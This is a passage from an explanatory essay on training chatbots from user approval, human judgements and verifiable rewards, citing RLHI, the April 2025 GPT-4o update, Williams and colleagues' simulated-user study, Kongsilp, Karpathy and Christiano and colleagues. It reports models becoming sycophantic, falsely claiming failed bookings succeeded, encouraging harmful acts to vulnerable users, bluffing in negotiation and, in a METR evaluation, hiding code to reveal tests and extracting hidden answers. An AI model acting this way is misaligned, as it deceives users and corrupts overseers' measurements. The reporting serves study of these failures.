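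In tests with simulated users, the method also adapted a model to one person's taste. After 50 exchanges with a user who liked short, casual answers, the adapted Qwen3-4B beat the original more than 85% of the time. When the researchers reversed the user's taste after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new one. The same Qwen3-8B model played the user and judged the results, so real people might notice a smaller difference.

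Jin and colleagues also aim to tailor replies to individual users. Their approach, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), has two versions. In the first, the model rewrites its reply to address the user's complaint, and DPO trains it to prefer the rewrite. The second version needs no complaint. A language model briefly summarises the user's preferences from past conversations. Given this summary, a reward model picks the best and worst of 64 replies, and DPO trains on that pair.

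The version with user descriptions won 77.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The version with rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the users in that experiment were simulated and only pointed out which step of a mathematical solution was wrong. A study with human judges supported the gains in personalisation and instruction-following.

In their main experiments, Jin and colleagues kept the WildChat users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama 3.1 8B. This is a weakness because a complaint about ChatGPT's reply may not apply to Llama's. They did discard rewrites that their reward model scored below the original, and found this kind of filtering essential. The method therefore still relies on a model of what people like to decide which of their reactions to learn from.

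### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had already used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to shape ChatGPT when it prepared an update to GPT-4o in the spring of 2025. The update added a new reward based on those clicks and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI later wrote that each change had looked beneficial by itself. Together, they appear to have weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

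A made-up example shows how an extra reward can do this. Suppose the main reward scores a candid assessment of the coffee van plan at 1.0 and a flattering one at 0.4, while the thumbs reward scores them at 0.2 and 0.9. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, the candid reply wins by 0.84 to 0.50. If its weight falls to 40% and the scores stay the same, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.52.

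OpenAI's checks before the launch gave mixed results. The model did well on the standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch process had no test for it. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users. But an A/B test measures thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so a model that had learned to earn thumbs-ups was likely to do well in it.

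OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI responded late on Sunday by changing the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said it would block a launch over problems such as deception or personality, even if the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and let users who want to give feedback opt in to an early trial. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Measuring long-term satisfaction should catch advice that users come to regret, but not advice whose harm they never notice.

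This is the best-documented case of learning from user approval going wrong in a widely used product, as ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The case is weaker evidence about the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment, and published no figures for how much each change contributed.

### Learning whom to deceive

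An experiment can isolate the effect of approval, but some of the relevant experiments would be unethical to run on the public. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model talked to them, received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and learned from these labels through repeated rounds of KTO.

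In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, people told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for supporting them. The model had been through safety training and behaved well at first, but it learned to encourage them within a few rounds. Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour.

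Real users wouldn't all reward such replies, so the researchers made only some of the therapy users easy to exploit. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. In the main test, the background information hinted that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without that hint.

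Harm to so few people would hardly affect an average. Suppose 80% of ordinary users approve of good advice. Among the vulnerable 2%, 40% approve of good advice and 95% approve of harmful encouragement. If the system switches from good advice to harmful encouragement for the vulnerable users only, overall approval rises from 79.2% to 80.3%, and a developer watching that figure would see a slight improvement.

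Standard tests didn't reliably reveal the problem either. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original model on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and the model trained with 2% vulnerable users showed no difference. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved some of these scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data.

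Williams and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped. In the booking setting, the filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. GPT-4o-mini had more trouble recognising this as harmful, so those conversations stayed in the training data.

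The experiment shows that a common training method can lead a model to find and exploit a weakness in its ratings, but it doesn't show how often real people reward manipulation. Language models produced the ratings, following instructions designed to make them exploitable, and the researchers call one of their four settings unrealistic. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will judge its reply, so it can't tailor its manipulation to that person. A user's own messages, or a stored description like the one in RLHI, give a personalised system information it could use this way, though Jin and colleagues don't report such manipulation.

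### Thanks for a task that failed

A system can also learn the wrong lesson without deceiving the user, if she thanks it for something that didn't work. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) examines what happens when a small model trains every night on the day's apparently successful attempts. This single-author study covers 127 simulated runs, some lasting a simulated year, with Qwen3 models of 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters.

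Most of the runs took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model had to find and buy what a user described. The runs differed mainly in who decided which attempts to learn from. Kongsilp compared five kinds of judge:

| Judge | What it used | Average score after 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | How well the purchase matched the request | 63 |
| Stated verdict | The simulated user's reaction, read without error | 42 |
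| Separate reader | The user's request, next action and words | 40 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27 |
| The model itself, with feedback | Its own steps, purchase and the user's words | 23 |

Without learning, the score was 14. The result for the separate reader comes from a second experiment with the same simulated user. Models that judged themselves improved for about a week and then got worse. In the year-long runs, those that also received the user's reactions peaked at 52 around the sixth day and ended at 5, while the one run given the true outcome ended at 61.

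The users in these first experiments reacted plainly to the result. When Kongsilp made them more polite, an improved version of the separate reader began scoring politeness as success. One user who had received nothing wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left, and the reader gave this the highest score. Three of the five runs collapsed after learning from one to three such messages on the first night.

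The next version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result, and ignored the reaction if not. On recorded reactions, it classified 1.0% of polite complaints and abandoned attempts as successes, down from 15.8%. Four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. By day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, although nearly all their lessons were still correct. They found about two usable lessons a day, compared with about 20 for runs that learned from the true outcome. Kongsilp doesn't know whether this shortage caused the decline.

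A user's clear verdict doesn't help if the user doesn't know what happened. Kongsilp also tested the reader on τ²-bench, a customer-service simulation in which the agent changes bookings or orders in a database that the customer can't see. Of the conversations the reader chose as lessons, 80% were failures. The reader correctly interpreted the customers' sincere thanks, but the customers didn't know that the agent had, for example, used the wrong payment method or broken a rule.

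After 30 days of training on customers' reactions, the larger model's success rate over all test tasks fell from 23% to 4%. Training on the true outcome also lowered it, from 23% to 13%, perhaps because most of the successful examples came from airline tasks and the model got worse at the others. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The evidence is clearer for airline tasks, which both groups had trained on. Success on those tasks rose from 28% to 35% with the true outcome and fell from 25% to 2% with customers' reactions.

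Kongsilp designed the shop's users, and a language model played the customers on τ²-bench, so real people may be more or less polite than either group. Nearly all the improvement in WebShop came from learning to complete a purchase instead of running out of steps, which is much simpler than learning to advise someone. Larger models may also be better judges of their own work.

Kongsilp recommends trusting users' verdicts only on results they can check. In the letter example, the woman can tell straight away whether a draft is too long or gets her friend's name wrong, so her corrections on those points are good training data. She can't yet tell whether the letter will mend the friendship, so her thanks at the end of the chat are weak evidence that it will.

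Kongsilp also suggests learning from later actions, such as a returned purchase or a cancelled booking, since people don't return goods out of politeness. Nobody has tested this over long runs, and the actions would be harder to interpret for open-ended conversation. A return visit alone is ambiguous, but it would be a good sign if the woman came back for help answering her friend's reply.

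## How does learning from human judgement compare with learning from a true score?

In Kongsilp's simulated shop, models that learned from the true outcome did better than models that learned from users' reactions. An open-ended conversation has no true outcome, so systems learn from people's judgements instead. In simple games and robot tasks, learning from judgements rather than a true score reduces performance surprisingly little. It probably reduces performance more when people can't recognise a good move, or when training goes on long enough for the system to exploit their mistakes. But systems exploit true scores too, and some true scores give very little information per attempt.

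### AlphaGo trained on opinions

In *RLHF is just barely RL*, Karpathy (2024) argues for true scores by imagining AlphaGo trained with RLHF. People would compare pairs of Go positions and choose the one they liked better. After perhaps 100,000 comparisons, a reward model would learn to imitate their choices, and the program would learn to reach positions that the model scored highly. Karpathy calls such a reward a "vibe check" and thinks it would have produced nothing interesting, whereas the real AlphaGo trained on wins and overtook the best human players.

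One of his reasons is that liking a position is only a proxy for winning, a measure that stands in for the real goal. Suppose one move captures a corner and wins 45% of the time, while another gives up a few stones and wins 55% of the time. If 70% of raters prefer the position after the capture, the Bradley–Terry model scores that position 0.85 higher than the other, and training steers the program towards the weaker move.

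A learned judge can work when it is trained on a true score. AlphaGo used a network to estimate how good a position was, and Silver and colleagues trained it on the results of 30 million games rather than people's opinions of the positions.

How much this matters for a chatbot depends on the request. A joke is meant to make people laugh, so their reaction is close to the real goal. But the man's reaction to the coffee van plan is a poor guide to whether he will lose his savings. Karpathy gives four examples of tasks that lack an objective reward: summarising an article, answering a slightly ambiguous question about installing software, telling a joke, and rewriting Java code in Python. Rewriting code no longer seems to belong on that list, because a program can often run the same tests on both versions.

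### When to stop training

Karpathy considers over-optimisation a much worse problem than a misleading proxy. He describes chatbots that start answering many requests with "The the the the the the". Developers can add that reply to the reward model's training data as a bad example, but he expects the policy to find another bad reply, so they have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand updates. AutoJudge's collapse and Gao and colleagues' curves support him on this point.

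Developers also treat the two kinds of reward differently. Lambert reports in *Lecture 5* of his 2026 course that developers usually set β, the weight of the KL penalty, to zero when training on single-turn maths problems, because rewards based on checked answers are hard to over-optimise. They are bringing the penalty back for agents that carry out long tasks, though mainly to keep training stable.

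### Do raters set a ceiling?

Raters may also limit how good a system can become. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that a system can't discover better strategies if its raters don't appreciate them. They contrast this with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that found fundamentally new strategies in chess and Go and changed how people play both games. Raters who had learned the older strategies might well have rated some of the new ones poorly.

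Silver and Sutton's alternative is a grounded reward, which measures the consequences of an action. A person can still provide it: an expert who reads a cake recipe has to guess how the cake will turn out, but someone who eats the cake can report whether it tasted good. For the letter to the estranged friend, a grounded reward might be the friend's reply. They suggest that a network could combine such signals to suit the user's goal, such as exam results for someone learning Spanish, and that the user's satisfaction could then guide changes to the combination. But their list of possible signals also includes likes, visits and profit, and the GPT-4o update shows the danger of learning from likes.

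The main reply to the ceiling argument is that judging is often easier than doing. Karpathy himself uses this point to explain why RLHF helps at all. Most people would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips, but they could choose a good one from several. Suppose the quality of a model's letters follows a bell curve, and a contractor's impressions correlate at 0.7 with true quality. If she picks her favourite of four letters, it will on average be about 0.7 standard deviations better than a typical one, even if she couldn't have written any of them. After training on such choices, the model writes better letters, and she can choose again. The ceiling is the point where she can no longer tell which letter is better, which may be well above what she could write herself.

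### Hiding the score

Researchers can make this comparison by hiding a game's score from the system and using it only to check the results. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* with eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, usually in three to five seconds.

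The reward model scored each moment of a clip, added up the scores, and predicted the contractor's choice with the Bradley–Terry formula. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability of a choice never exceeded 95%, however large the gap in scores. The policy trained on the predicted reward while people kept judging its latest behaviour.

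For comparison, the researchers also trained some policies on the true score and others on the choices of a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with the higher true score.

| Task | Who made the choices | Result compared with training on the true score |
|---|---|---|
| Eight robot tasks | People, 700 choices | Nearly as good |
| Eight robot tasks | Simulated judge, 1,400 choices | Slightly better |
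| BeamRider and Pong | Simulated judge, 3,300 choices | As good or close |
| Seaquest and Qbert | Simulated judge | Close in the end, but slower |
| Space Invaders and Breakout | Simulated judge | Worse, but much better than at the start |
| Enduro | People, 5,500 choices | Better |
| Qbert | People, 5,500 choices | Failed to beat the first level |

Learning from human judgement worked better than learning from the true score on Enduro, a driving game. A beginner rarely passes another car by luck, so the true score gave little help, whereas the contractors gave credit for any progress towards passing one. However, another standard learning method did about as well with the true score, so the advantage depended on the method. Each result with human choices also came from a single run.

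Collecting new judgements throughout training was important. When all the choices came from the start of training, the policy for Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. This supports Karpathy's warning about training against a fixed reward model, but it also suggests that people can correct some of the reward model's mistakes if they keep judging.

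The researchers then tried tasks that had no score. From 900 choices that they made themselves in less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips and land upright each time. A good backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define with a formula or demonstrate by controlling the robot's joints. The researchers could judge success only by watching the result.

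None of this refutes the argument about AlphaGo. A person can tell within two seconds whether a robot is moving forward, but may not be able to tell how good a Go move was until a hundred moves later. Christiano and colleagues suspect that people failed to teach an agent to play Qbert because short clips of the game are confusing. A single message of advice can be just as hard to judge.

### Turning choices back into rewards

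A choice between two attempts contains less information than an exact score for each. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) nevertheless prove, in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, that learning from choices often needs no theory of its own. They use an interface that converts people's choices into rewards for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

The interface starts with a set of possible reward functions and one randomly generated reference attempt. When the algorithm needs a reward for a new attempt, the interface calculates how much higher each remaining function scores it than the reference. If the functions nearly agree on the difference, the interface returns it as the reward without human input. Otherwise, people compare the new attempt with the reference several times. If they prefer the new attempt 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a difference of about 1,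 which becomes the reward. The interface then discards any functions that fit the people's answers badly.

The algorithm needs no more attempts than it would with true rewards. The number of questions for people grows roughly as

d² / (α² × g²)

where d measures how complicated the possible reward functions are, g is the error in rewards that the algorithm can tolerate, and α is the smallest slope of the curve that turns gaps in reward into probabilities of being chosen. The formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so a long training run need not mean more work for people.

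The slope of the Bradley–Terry curve is 0.25 when two attempts are equally good, but only 0.0066 when the gap between them is 5 and people choose the better one 99.3% of the time. Allowing for gaps that large multiplies the bound on the number of questions by about 1,400. When nearly everyone prefers a sensible letter to gibberish, we can learn little from their choices about how much better the letter is.

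The proof assumes that a true reward exists and is among the functions considered at the start. It also assumes that researchers know the curve and that it is never flat. Wang and colleagues show that the best policy may be impossible to identify if the curve is unknown or can be flat.

Perfectly consistent judges can therefore be a problem. Suppose a cautious letter always gets a polite answer, while a bold one mends the friendship half the time and ends it otherwise. If ending the friendship is worth 0 and mending it is worth 1, the bold letter is worth 0.5 on average. Judges who always choose the better outcome will rank a polite answer between the two whether it is worth 0.4 or 0.6, but the bold letter is the better choice only if the polite answer is worth 0.4. If judges sometimes waver, how often they do so reveals the size of the gaps between outcomes.

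People's preferences may not come from any single score, either. A group could prefer letter A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by 60% to 40%. Wang and colleagues handle such cases by treating learning as a two-player game and looking for a mixture of policies that no rival beats more than half the time on average. In this example, sending each letter a third of the time would meet that condition.

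These results are about how efficiently a system can learn what people prefer. They don't address whether people prefer the right things, because the theorem's "true reward" is whatever produces people's choices.

### Checking answers with a program

In mathematics and code, developers can avoid raters by using verifiable rewards, which a program assigns by checking the answer. Lambert gives the example of adding up the prime numbers below 20, where the reward is 1 if the program finds the answer 77. For code that calculates Fibonacci numbers, the program might check whether the tenth one is 55. An explanation of opportunity cost has no such check, because somebody has to decide whether it is clear and complete.

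Automatic checks allow training on a scale that human judges couldn't support. Silver and Sutton describe AlphaProof, the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years, then generated 100 million more with the help of a system that checks proofs. Even at four seconds per proof, which is too little time to check a difficult one, one person would need more than 50 years of full-time work to judge 100 million.

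Training on maths doesn't seem to make a model much better at chat. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) found that open models trained mainly on maths did worse on WildBench than standard chat models. Differences in the models' other training may explain part of the gap.

The habit of thinking before answering was more useful. Bhaskar and colleagues trained small models to write out their reasoning before replying to ordinary requests from WildChat, and an ordinary reward model scored the replies. They paired each model with one that had the same training without the reasoning. This table shows how scores changed when they added reasoning, with GRPO as the training method:

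| Starting model | Average of three chat tests | Creative writing | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.1 → 35.4 | 84.2 → 80.9 | 61.2 → 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 → 34.7 | 60.9 → 65.7 | 72.8 → 67.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.8 → 44.0 | 83.6 → 84.3 | 71.7 → 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.8 → 39.2 | 72.6 → 75.6 | 73.1 → 71.5 |

Reasoning improved the chat average for all four, but three of them lost some general knowledge. The best of these 8-billion-parameter models scored 50.4 on WildBench, ahead of GPT-4o's 46.2. GPT-4o is a much stronger general model, so the smaller model's lead may be due as much to the test as to the training. Language models judged the chat tests and a model supplied the reward, so people still need to confirm that the replies are better.

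By 2026, developers were largely using both approaches together. Lambert says that the clean distinction between human feedback and verifiable rewards is useful for teaching but rare in practice, where training mixes rewards and also uses rubrics. For example, NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano with both. Lambert considers it an open question whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or brings out those they already have. If it mostly brings out existing abilities, training on a true score may not take language models as far beyond people as it took AlphaZero.

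### Can a conversation become a game?

Another way to get a true score is to give the conversation a winner. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues had two chatbots divide a collection of books, hats and balls. Each item had a different value for each chatbot, neither knew the other's values, and a chatbot's score was the value of what it received. When both chatbots learned from their scores by negotiating with each other, their language drifted away from English, because the score didn't depend on whether a person could understand them. The researchers limited the drift by training only one chatbot at a time and including human negotiations in the training.

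The chatbots got better deals, but they also learned to pretend to want a worthless item so that they could concede it later. Nobody had programmed them to do this. A score for the deal rewards a successful bluff as well as a good argument.

Cicero, Meta's 2022 system, plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private before moving at the same time. In 40 online games, it scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of people who had played more than one game. Its developers kept most of the strategy separate from the writing, so one part planned moves and a language model trained on human players' messages wrote messages to fit the plan. The game's score shaped the planning, and imitating human players kept the messages in readable English.

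Neither system makes open-ended conversation look much like Go. A developer could invent a game in which the assistant wins if a simulated friend agrees to meet. But the assistant might win by using guilt or false promises, which the user wouldn't want in her letter. The developer would have to add rules against them, and somebody would have to judge whether a letter broke the rules.

### The faults of true scores

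Karpathy has since become more sceptical of true scores as well. According to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning" for LLM training*, he regards reward functions as unreliable and easy to game, though he still expects their use to grow. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he compared reinforcement learning to "sucking supervision through a straw". If a model makes 100 attempts at a maths problem and gets three right, training reinforces any wrong turns in those three attempts along with the right answer.

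Each result in that example carries little information. When only 3% of attempts succeed, checking one attempt provides an average of 0.19 bits. One noisy human choice provides 0.36 bits if raters agree 73% of the time. A correct check on a hard problem can therefore be less informative than an unreliable opinion, although the check costs far less. Developers can get more information from each check by choosing problems of suitable difficulty. Lambert reports that many keep only those the model solves roughly 20% to 80% of the time. At either end of that range, a result provides 0.72 bits.

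A system can also raise a true score without doing what the score was meant to reward. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, the program drove in circles in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into others, but the program still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

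Recent models find subtler loopholes. In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). The model sometimes hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup.

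METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that the model could complete half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. The tests ran automatically, but the estimate depended on a judgement about which solutions were legitimate.

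This was an evaluation, so it doesn't show that training on test results caused the cheating. METR also notes that the wording of instructions can affect it. But the result weakens the contrast with Go. Passing the tests is only a proxy for writing a program that works, whereas winning is the whole aim of Go.

The cost of human judgement also varies greatly. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 choices between clips would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, or 0.7 cents each. Finch and colleagues' annotators took 4.4 minutes to compare two conversations. At the same wage, each comparison would cost about 53 cents, and 5,000 would cost roughly $2,700. The table uses these figures.

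| Source of the reward | Cost per judgement | Noise | Ceiling | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning a game such as Go | A little computing | None in the result, but a lot when crediting one move | The best play the rules allow | Good moves in lost games count as bad |
| Points in a game such as CoastRunners | A little computing | None in the count | The highest score, which may not be the best play | Collecting points without finishing the race |
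| Tests of maths or code | Usually a little computing | Low if the tests are sound | Whatever the tests can check | Passing the tests without doing the task |
| People choosing between short clips | 0.7 cents | Some random answers | The best behaviour people can recognise in seconds | Missing what happens after the clip |
| People choosing between conversations | About 53 cents | High, especially for close pairs | The best conversation people can recognise | Rewarding length or flattery |
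| A reward model trained on people's choices | A little computing, after paying for the choices | Little for repeated scores, but it copies people's shared errors | Usually no higher than its raters' judgement | High scores for strange replies that nobody has judged |
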